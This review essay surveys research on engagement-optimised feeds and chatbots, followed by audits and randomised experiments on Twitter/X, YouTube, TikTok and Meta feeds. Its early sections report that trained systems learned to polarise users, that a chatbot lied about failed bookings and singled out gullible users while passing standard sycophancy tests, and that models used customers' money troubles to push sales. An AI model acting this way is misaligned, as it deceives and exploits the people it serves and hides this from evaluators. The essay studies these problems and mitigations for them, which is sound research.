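Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a political feed that made 30 recommendations to each of five users, one user at a time. Each recommended post came from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Drawing on work by the sociologist Christopher Bail, they assumed that posts from the opposing side make partisans more likely to click on their own side's posts, up to a 75% chance.

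A Q-learning system rewarded for clicks learned a three-phase strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session working out their politics. It then showed them mainly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist, whom it couldn't polarise, posts that suited them from the start. The strategy also carried over to users who had not appeared in training.

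A much cruder strategy, which recommended at random for the first ten posts and then stayed with the most successful source, earned a similar number of clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising strategy although a safer one was about as good. The similar number of clicks also suggests that, in this setting, a company could have prevented most of the tampering without losing many clicks. The result depends heavily on the assumption about opposing posts. If those posts had made users more moderate, training would not have favoured showing them.

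### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Users tell chatbots a lot about themselves, which makes susceptible users easier to recognise. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The chatbot had already had safety training and almost always behaved well at the start. Within a few rounds, it had learned harmful behaviour in each of the four situations tested.

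In one simulation, the chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. The simulated users gave poor ratings when told about the error, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York. In another simulation, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. The simulation assumed that those who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and more users went ahead. This is the longer path in the causal diagram, with advice in place of the post and a rating in place of the click. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up is unrealistic.

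They also tested what happens if only a few users reward bad advice. In conversations resembling therapy, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. The researchers gave some users background notes implying that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, and had only these users reward encouragement. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to single them out when the notes didn't mention gullibility. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language found no difference between this chatbot and the original.

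Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety examples, until they made up as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce it but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot trained this way no longer lied about successful bookings but steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

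The chatbot mostly learned harmful behaviour that won immediate approval, without long-term planning, so a short horizon did not prevent it. The conversations lasted one or two turns. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much.

The researchers designed how the simulated users rated the chatbot, so the experiment shows what training can do if a small minority of real users rate chatbots the same way and those ratings are used in training. Paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the model normally knows nothing about them and can only learn tricks that work on raters in general.

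Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 existing models for similar targeting, without training them to do it. They had each model act as a company's chat assistant and told it to promote whichever of two options it did not recommend without a sales goal. In one scenario, an airline customer says money is extremely tight and asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. With no sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

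Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do so. In the nine open models, a customer saying that money was tight increased this kind of pressure by 10.4 percentage points compared with saying that money was no issue, after allowing for how the models behaved without a goal. Anxiety increased it by 6.7 points. But the models used a customer's lack of knowledge less often than a claim to be well informed. The exception among the 15, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies.

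Here, somebody did intend the sale, but the basic instruction contained nothing about exploiting the customer's troubles. The models could already do that, so they would not have to learn it from scratch through training on user feedback. This experiment was not designed to test whether such training makes them do it more often.

### Evidence from deployed systems

All of these experiments used simulated users or scripted messages. No published study seems to have shown that a recommender system in public use has learned to shift its users' preferences because doing so increased later engagement. The feed simulations assume that posts change people in ways a system can exploit, and show that ordinary training methods are then enough for it to learn to do so. They can't show that real people change so predictably, or that the gain in engagement is large enough for a system to detect among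 everything else that affects clicks.

Companies already use training methods that could lead a system to change its users, though. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook has built reinforcement learning into its systems, and YouTube has explored training over longer horizons. Williams and colleagues note that some chatbot developers repeatedly retrain on feedback from their users. Deployed chatbots flatter people, but in 2024 it was still unclear how much of this came from training on approval and how much from imitating human text.

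Even if an experiment on real users found that a feed changes their opinions, it might not show that the system learned to do so because this increased clicks. A better test would randomly assign users to versions trained over short or long horizons, and check whether the long-horizon version moves people further towards whatever makes them click more. Only the platform could run this test. Carroll and colleagues observe in their paper on manipulation that outsiders need the owner's permission to study a deployed system closely, and that companies rarely give it when the findings could damage their reputation.

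### Changing the objective

A short horizon removes the incentive in the worked example, but selection between versions can bring it back. Some influence also increases clicks immediately. Suppose a neutral post gets 0.5 clicks each time, while a misleading headline gets 0.6 once, after which the disappointed user clicks on everything at a rate of 0.3. The headline gets more clicks over one step (0.6 against 0.5) but fewer over two (0.9 against 1.0). A longer horizon helps here because it counts the clicks lost when users lose trust, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A system that optimises only for the next step also can't learn useful behaviour that takes several steps, such as teaching someone a difficult concept.

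Krueger and colleagues tried to keep the horizon short in practice by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This reduced cooperation in the small games to nearly the level seen with ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations. The method did not work well in the simulated news service.

Another approach keeps the long horizon but penalises the system for changing people's preferences. Preferences change anyway, so the penalty needs a baseline. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use a "natural shift" as the baseline, meaning how a user's preferences would develop if the feed chose posts at random. They train a model to infer users' preferences from records of their past choices, then use it to predict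 how a new recommender would change those preferences before anyone deploys it. The new objective adds up how well the chosen posts suit the user's current, original and naturally shifted preferences.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated users whose choices were easier to predict when they had certain tastes, so a system could gain by shifting users towards those tastes. The table gives average totals for the case where they knew exactly how the users' preferences changed.

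| System | Engagement | Fit with original preferences | Fit with naturally shifted preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one, but its posts were worth nothing to users by their original standards. The penalty reversed that but reduced the long-horizon system's engagement by 30%. The researchers call this loss slight, though a company that depends on advertising might disagree. The last two columns also favour the penalised system, because they measure what it was trained to achieve. When the researchers estimated users' preferences instead of knowing them, they overestimated how well the system without a penalty did, but still ranked it below the one with the penalty.

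Real preferences are harder to recover, because nobody can observe them directly to check the model. The researchers also chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and not every real setting will be like that. Their baseline, a stream of random posts, is an odd substitute for life without a feed. Even with a perfect baseline, the penalty would also apply to good influence, such as correcting the moon-landing sceptic.

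Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose leaving the effect on the user out of the calculation instead. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to say what it should be like, and suggest political beliefs as an example. Their system scores each action as if the delicate part developed as it would have after some default action. In the worked example, this would hold the user's click rate on provocative posts at 0.4. Ten provocative posts would then score 4.0 and ten neutral posts 5.0, and a longer horizon would not change which scores higher. *Agent Incentives* offers a similar remedy, which is to reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of the user's actual clicks.

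A system with no incentive to change people may still change them as a side effect, so Farquhar and colleagues have to assume that beliefs are fairly robust against influence that isn't aimed at them. Their method also needs a causal model of the user, because experiments alone can't generally isolate the effect along one path over more than a single step. A model of someone's preferences also goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the feed, but would go on seeing very little political content. Updating the model from the user's clicks would fix this, but would also include any changes the feed had caused. *Discovering Agents* (2022) raises a further doubt about rewarding predicted clicks. On one plausible reading, the redesigned recommender would still adapt if people began to respond differently to its recommendations,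 which is a sign that it is influencing them in pursuit of a goal.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each either rewards some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be of much use. Much of the difficulty is in deciding which version of a person the system should satisfy. If it is the final version, converting Bob counts as a success, because the converted Bob approves. If it is the original version and Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will steer him back to his old beliefs whenever he begins to doubt them. Serving original preferences can even make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one.

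They devised one of the eight objectives themselves. It permits influence only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as having no system. This would allow plenty of teaching and therapy, but in Bob's case the only strategy that qualifies is to do nothing. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) suggest that designers should stop treating preferences as a fixed target and regulate how systems affect the way preferences develop. One of their conditions is that people endorse any changes on reflection. A system might meet that condition by changing what people endorse, which is also a problem for Frankfurt's account of autonomy.

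## What do engagement-ranked feeds show people?

Researchers use audits to find out what real feeds show people, since simulations only show what a feed could learn to do to its users. In some audits, volunteers let researchers copy their feeds. In others, a program runs automated accounts, known as sock puppets, and records what the platform recommends to them. Audits measure exposure, so they can establish that one feed contains more angry posts than another, but not how people react to those posts.

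### Twitter's two feeds compared

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one for 806 American users. In February 2023, the volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while hiding the page from them. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each volunteer followed. The volunteers then read the tweets from both feeds in random order and answered questions about each one, such as which emotions its author expressed and whether a political tweet showed out-group animosity (hostility towards the author's political opponents). Because both feeds belonged to the same person at the same moment, differences between users can't explain why one was angrier.

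The table gives the differences in SDs, based on how much each outcome varied in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Ranked feed minus chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |

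The difference looks smaller in percentages. In the ranked feed, 62% of political tweets expressed anger and 46% expressed out-group animosity, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Political tweets were often angry even without engagement ranking, but users saw a higher proportion of angry ones with it.

The researchers expected the ranked tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether a feed makes users come back. Readers reported slightly more happiness (0.12 SD), but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. They answered the questions about the two political sides straight after each tweet, so their answers show how they reacted to that tweet and may not reflect a lasting change of attitude.

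In this audit, the ranked feed showed people a larger share of political tweets from their opponents than the chronological feed did (about 16%, compared with 11%). The share from the reader's own side hardly differed (50% and 48%). These results don't support critics' frequent claim that ranked feeds create "filter bubbles" that hide opposing views.

*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data for 188 left-leaning and 188 right-leaning participants and also found less political sorting in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones. The ranked feeds drew on about half as many accounts (11,800 instead of 22,900) and gave some of them far more prominence. Elon Musk, Twitter's new owner, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the ranked feeds of 179.

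Right-leaning accounts also gained visibility from the ranking. Twitter's own randomised experiment had already found an advantage for right-leaning politicians and news sources, though no sign that the ranking favoured extreme groups. In the reanalysis, the right's advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how an account posted, whether Musk replied to it or retweeted it, and whether it was verified. Agitating posts and Musk's attention were both correlated with greater visibility. The ranking may therefore have rewarded a style of posting that was more common on the right, rather than right-wing politics as such. These correlations don't establish the cause, but readers saw more right-leaning accounts either way.

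### What users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues also asked the volunteers, for each tweet they had read, whether they wanted to see more like it. Overall, the volunteers rated the ranked feed's tweets only slightly higher than the chronological feed's (0.06 SD), and they rated its political tweets lower (−0.18 SD). Yet Twitter's internal experiments had found that the ranked feed makes people spend more time on the site. At least for politics, what keeps people on the site seems to differ from what they say they want to see.

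YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% prefer algorithmic ones, but that the heaviest users prefer algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. Survey answers aren't necessarily a better guide to what people want than clicks are, since people may say they want calm, informative posts because it sounds respectable.

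The researchers then built a third feed for each volunteer from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the volunteer most wanted to see. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's ranked feed, but volunteers' feelings about the two political sides afterwards did not differ significantly between the two feeds. Almost all of the reduction in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the volunteer's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. A platform that gave people what they asked for might therefore strengthen echo chambers, where people mostly meet opinions they already hold.

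This may be partly because there were so few tweets to choose from. Twitter's ranking had already selected about half of them for engagement, and readers might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if the pool had contained more of them. The researchers also tried using out-group animosity only to break ties between tweets that a volunteer wanted equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The volunteers were younger than Twitter's users in a 2020 survey and more likely to be Democrats (56% against 43%).

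### Personal values and promoted posts on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared people's feeds with their general values instead of their opinions of single posts. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users of X, matched to the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported their own values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of 19 values, which include caring, tradition and personal security. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values expressed in each post in their feeds.

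The researchers looked at posts from the accounts each participant followed and estimated which values expressed in a post made it more likely to appear in the "For You" feed. X tended to promote posts about security, tradition and following rules, and to demote posts about caring, dependability and concern for others.

They then compared each participant's ordering of the 19 values with the ordering in the posts, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The average correlation between people's values and the posts of accounts they followed was 0.30, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The correlation between people's values and those the ranking promoted was −0.15. This is weak, but the correlation would be positive if the feed promoted people's stated values.

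| Correlation with users' stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Same, in the replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values in posts they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The replication confirmed the difference between the parties but found a slight positive correlation for Republicans. The evidence that X's ranking conflicts with users' values is therefore much stronger for Democrats.

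Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain this. People like and repost what they agree with, but sometimes reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, but X's ranking gave them far more weight than likes. If Democrats more often reply to posts that offend their values, the ranking could learn to show them more such posts, which would draw more replies.

Another possible explanation is the mix of content on the platform. Across X, the posts that attract the most engagement fit Republicans' values better than Democrats'. A model that learned from everyone's reactions might promote those posts to everyone, so Democrats would see posts that fit their values less well even if they never argued with anybody. In an experiment on X, Gauthier and colleagues also found that the platform's ranking promoted conservative content. Epstein told 404 Media that either explanation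 was possible and that choosing between them would take more research.

The evidence about replies is thin: the researchers recorded 961 reactions from 149 participants, and only about 65 (6.8%) were replies. They also stress that nobody has tested the mechanism experimentally. Stanford HAI helped to fund the work, and its article *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further than the paper by reporting that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. In the paper, likes and reposts went mostly to posts that matched people's values.

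Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed part of the mechanism in a response quoted by 404 Media. Bier wrote that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", and that the company knew angry replies were leading people to see more of it. According to Bier, X had changed this a month earlier by multiplying the reply prediction by 15 for friends' posts, which cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier gave no data, and no independent check seems to have been published. The change favours friends' posts over strangers', whereas Epstein and colleagues compared posts from followed accounts with one another. X's change could therefore have removed many infuriating posts by strangers without altering the pattern they found.

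### Do recommendations lead to extremist videos?

The main worry about YouTube was that its recommendations would lead viewers step by step from ordinary videos to extreme ones, down a "rabbit hole". In 2020, Ribeiro and colleagues traced recommendations from channels that presented themselves as intellectual to channels of the far-right "alt-right". The same year, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid published a long-running check on YouTube's promise to recommend fewer conspiracy videos, and found that it recommended them less often but had not stopped.

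Studies of real viewers had different results. Hosseinmardi, Watts and colleagues concluded in 2021 that people watched radical videos mainly because they wanted to. Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that subscriptions and links from other websites helped bring viewers to extremist channels. Media Bias Detector's *Examining media coverage of misinformation* cites a study in which only 0.4% of algorithmic recommendations led to videos from extremist channels.

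These findings are compatible because automated accounts test what a viewer could reach by following recommendations, while viewing records show what people actually watch. Suppose one in twenty recommendations leads to a conspiracy channel. An automated account that follows twenty recommendations at random has a 64% chance of reaching such a channel at least once. A person who never clicks on such titles won't reach one, while someone looking for them will find them quickly. YouTube also changed its system between some of the studies.

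As Efstratiou and colleagues explain, automated accounts show how a recommender treats a user whose behaviour the researchers control, but recommenders learn from what people choose, so it is hard to tell what the recommender adds to those choices. Real people's viewing records include their choices, but past recommendations may have shaped them. To separate the influence of users' choices from that of recommendations, some researchers now run automated accounts in pairs, with one copying a real person's viewing and the other following the recommendations.

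The same exposure can be large as a total and small as a percentage. The Computational Social Science Lab's *What public discourse gets wrong about misinformation online* gives the example of posts by Russian trolls before the 2016 American election. The posts reached as many as 126 million people on Facebook but made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds. Neither figure shows whether a small group of users saw many of these posts.

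### Recent audits of YouTube and TikTok

YouTube's recommendations can also draw on what people do elsewhere on the web. For *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026) ran 100 automated accounts, some of which read news articles that fact-checkers had rated false. The text of recommended videos then became slightly more similar to known false claims, by 0.013 on a scale where 1 means a perfect match, but only in a browser that let Google track this reading and not in one that blocked tracking. The result is preliminary, and a video that debunks a claim may resemble it as closely as one that repeats it.

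Automated accounts are probably more realistic on TikTok than on YouTube, where viewers usually choose the next video from a list. TikTok plays the next video without asking, so its recommender has more control over what people see. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) used 68 automated accounts that appeared to be young Americans. A language model decided which videos each account would watch to the end, like and bookmark.

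In September 2025, the researchers had 32 of these accounts each search for and watch 25 videos about one divisive topic to signal an interest in it. The accounts then spent up to an hour a day on TikTok's "For You" page for 15 days, reacting to any videos about their topic or cooking. The table gives the number of videos on each topic that TikTok recommended to the eight accounts assigned to it.

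| Topic | Videos recommended |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Cooking videos gradually replaced videos about climate and vaccines, but not those about politics. Accounts that started with anti-vaccine videos saw an average of only two videos about vaccines in the whole period. Flat-earth videos increased at first, and accounts that liked them saw many more that supported the theory than disputed it. After five days, cooking videos replaced these too.

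TikTok's recommender did not lead these accounts deeper into conspiracy theories, although for a while it supplied flat-earth videos to accounts that had looked for them. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains the pattern, because hashtags about vaccines and US politics are similarly popular. TikTok may limit topics that attract misinformation, but an outside audit can't confirm this.

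Audits have produced conflicting results about which political side TikTok favours. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 323 runs with automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. Each partisan account first watched up to 400 videos favouring one party. Republican accounts then received about 12% more recommendations that matched their party than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 8% more recommendations that matched the opposing party than Republican accounts did. Likes, views and follower numbers did not explain the gap, which came mainly from videos attacking the other party. The researchers could classify only videos with English transcripts, about a quarter of those recommended.

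In January 2026, however, Pecher and colleagues found a tilt to the left in the political content recommended to four accounts that reacted equally to both sides. On a scale from −1 (all left-leaning) to +1 (all right-leaning), the recommendations moved from about −0.7 to −0.8. Both results would fit a feed that favours attacks on whichever party holds the White House, but neither team tested this. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States at the time may have influenced their result.

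*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) examined whether TikTok hides political videos from potential viewers. It tracked the reach of 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts hour by hour, across three contested topics. It found no evidence that TikTok was suppressing one side to a moderate or large degree, though it could have missed smaller differences.

Results also depend on how the automated accounts behave. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), accounts that passively watched partisan videos did not receive clearly political feeds. Pecher and colleagues' accounts, by contrast, liked and bookmarked every relevant video, which few real people do. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) warns that such audits are hard to reproduce and that their findings soon go out of date.

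### How ranking changes what people post

All these audits treat the supply of posts as fixed. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that ranking also changes that supply. A ranked feed rewards some messages with attention, people who post learn what spreads, and the information available to everyone gradually changes. This could happen even if a few weeks with a different feed changed no reader's beliefs.

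If Clementson is right, comparisons with a chronological feed underestimate the total effect of ranking, because ranking has already shaped the posts in both feeds. The ranked feed may also have led readers to some of the accounts they follow.

The evidence is strongest for the first step in the argument. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranking selected angry and hostile tweets, and Efstratiou and colleagues found that accounts with more agitating posts gained visibility. The second step also has some support. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reports that users quickly learn from likes to share interesting, attention-grabbing posts, even inaccurate ones.

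The third step, a change in the overall supply, is harder to demonstrate. In *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, Chandio and Nithyanand (2026) combined a year of YouTube viewing records with surveys in August 2021 and August 2022. They compared 52 Americans who had become markedly more willing to support illegal or violent action for a cause with 286 whose attitudes had changed little. The first group watched videos with 6.8% more angry language than the second. The channels the first group particularly favoured used 39.8% more angry language in their videos than other channels. However, 70% of the favoured channels covered news and politics, compared with 34% of the others, which could explain much of the difference.

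The researchers also tested whether angry videos on one day helped to predict angry viewing over the following days, and the reverse. Both were true for the group that became more extreme, as one would expect if creators and audiences were encouraging each other. But these were two of 24 tests, one for each combination of language type, group and direction. Six of the 24 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about one, and probably more here, because the researchers reported whichever time lag gave the strongest result. News events could also have made creators and viewers angry within days of each other, since Russia invaded Ukraine and inflation rose sharply in this period. The researchers did not observe YouTube's ranking, so they can't show whether it led creators to make angry videos.

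## Do ranked feeds polarise the people who read them?

Researchers have randomly assigned people to different feeds and surveyed them afterwards to find out whether ranking changes their attitudes as well as what they see. The largest experiments, on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, found no change in political attitudes. Later experiments on X found that moving hostile posts up or down changed how people felt about the other party, and that switching on the ranked feed moved some opinions to the right.

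### Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 election

Before the 2020 American presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, let outside academics run experiments on both platforms. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block the results. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments that gave some volunteers a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and left the others with the ranked one. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform.

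Guess and colleagues found that users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. These users also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, though less uncivil language on Facebook. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. The experiment could have detected a change in affective polarisation as small as about 0.03 SD, or roughly one degree if the SD is 30 degrees.

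Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the echo-chamber theory more directly. They used Facebook's own estimates of users' politics to classify friends, Pages and groups. The typical American user got about 50% of posts from like-minded sources and 15% from sources with opposing politics. Only a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

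Over the same three months, the researchers moved like-minded posts down the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers. Like-minded sources made up 36% of the posts in this group's feeds, compared with 54% in the control group's. Posts from the other side made up 28% instead of 21%, and the rest of the difference came from sources that leaned neither way. None of the eight main measures of attitudes changed significantly, including affective polarisation, for which the experiment could have detected an effect as small as 0.019 standard deviations. The researchers also found no significant effects in 272 tests on subgroups, such as people with extreme views.

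Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons. Politics made up only about 7% of what a typical user saw, and Facebook is one source of information among many. People are also hard to persuade during a bitter campaign. Showing people fewer like-minded posts may not undo any effect those posts have already had. The researchers had ethical concerns about showing people more of these posts, so they reduced them instead.

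A third Meta experiment reduced the number of reshared posts. That didn't change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess.

### Meta's emergency changes

The ranked feed in these experiments differed from Facebook's usual one. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) points out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking during the study, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. In a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% after election day and stayed low until March.

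Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The emergency changes could account for about half of that difference. For every 100 untrustworthy posts in the chronological feed, the ranked feed had about 59. If the changes removed 24% of such posts from the ranked feed, it would have had about 78 without them, still 22% fewer than the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the experiment began almost six weeks before the election.

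Courthouse News reports that *Science* published the critique with a reply from the original researchers. Their paper had already acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly announced changes but the researchers had not discussed them much. The journal's editors also wrote an editorial to add a more prominent caveat to the paper's conclusions, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

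The critique shows that the experiment compared a chronological feed with an unusually cautious ranked one, but not that attitudes would have changed under Facebook's usual ranking. Nyhan and colleagues' volunteers used Facebook during the same weeks, so their results probably also reflect the emergency ranking.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a website that looked like YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 Americans. In the first three, people began with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos. The researchers took the recommendations from YouTube but changed the mix. The balanced version offered two videos from each side, while the slanted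 version offered three from the same side as the previous video and one from the other. People watched for 23 minutes on average.

Slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Only two groups' opinions shifted significantly, by 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and both groups were in the same minimum-wage experiment. The recommendations had no consistent effect on affective polarisation.

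The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory. People watched a fixed series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed equally extreme, and the two kinds of series had similar effects on their opinions. Moderates moved slightly towards whichever side their series supported, so the experiment could detect persuasion.

Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has shifted to those who say that algorithms polarise people. That is a reasonable reply to claims that YouTube quickly radicalises ordinary viewers. But the slanted and balanced recommendations led people to watch quite similar videos. Slanted recommendations raised the like-minded share of the videos people chose by about 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, which is only a quarter to half a video per person, since each person made four choices. The recommendations also didn't adapt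 to a viewer's history, as YouTube's can. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from months of viewing or effects on a small group of susceptible people.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching people to a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only how much hostile political content people saw. *Science* published the final version in 2025.

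The volunteers installed a browser extension that intercepted X's "For You" feed before it appeared on the screen. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Before the researchers changed the feeds, such posts made up about 11% of what the volunteers saw.

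The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. The feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. For the next seven, the extension either moved hostile posts far down the feed or inserted extra ones. The table compares each treatment group with its own control group.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
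|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, surveyed afterwards | +2.11 degrees | −2.48 degrees |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 degrees | −2.56 degrees |
| Anger, asked within the feed (0–100) | −5.05 points | +5.13 points |

The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the first effect on warmth in the later survey runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice the estimate. But chance would rarely produce effects in the expected direction in both experiments. Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, because 74% noticed no effect on their experience of X.

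Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years' growth in affective polarisation in the United States. This indicates the effect's size but doesn't mean that a week with a calmer feed undid three years of growing hostility. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the extra warmth lasted. The differences in anger and sadness were no longer significant in that survey.

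Increasing hostile posts by about a quarter had as large an effect as removing nine-tenths of them. This fits Nyhan and colleagues' suspicion that reducing exposure has less effect than increasing it, though the estimates are too imprecise to confirm it.

The researchers did not need X's cooperation. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, Tucker and Allen's commentary on the study, describes this as an important advantage because platforms rarely agree to such experiments.

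### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Most volunteers in the Meta experiments had presumably used ranked feeds for years, so those experiments measured what happens when people stop using them. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also measured what happens when people start. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between the ranked "For You" tab and the chronological "Following" tab. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About 85% of the 4,965 people in the final sample said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

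Before the experiment, 76% had used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could test switching in both directions. Some chronological users switched to the ranked feed and some ranked-feed users switched to the chronological one, while the rest of each group kept the feed they had. The table shows how those who switched differed from those who stayed.

| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
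|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points |
| Prioritised issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Did not view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| All political opinions combined (higher = more conservative) | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
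| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

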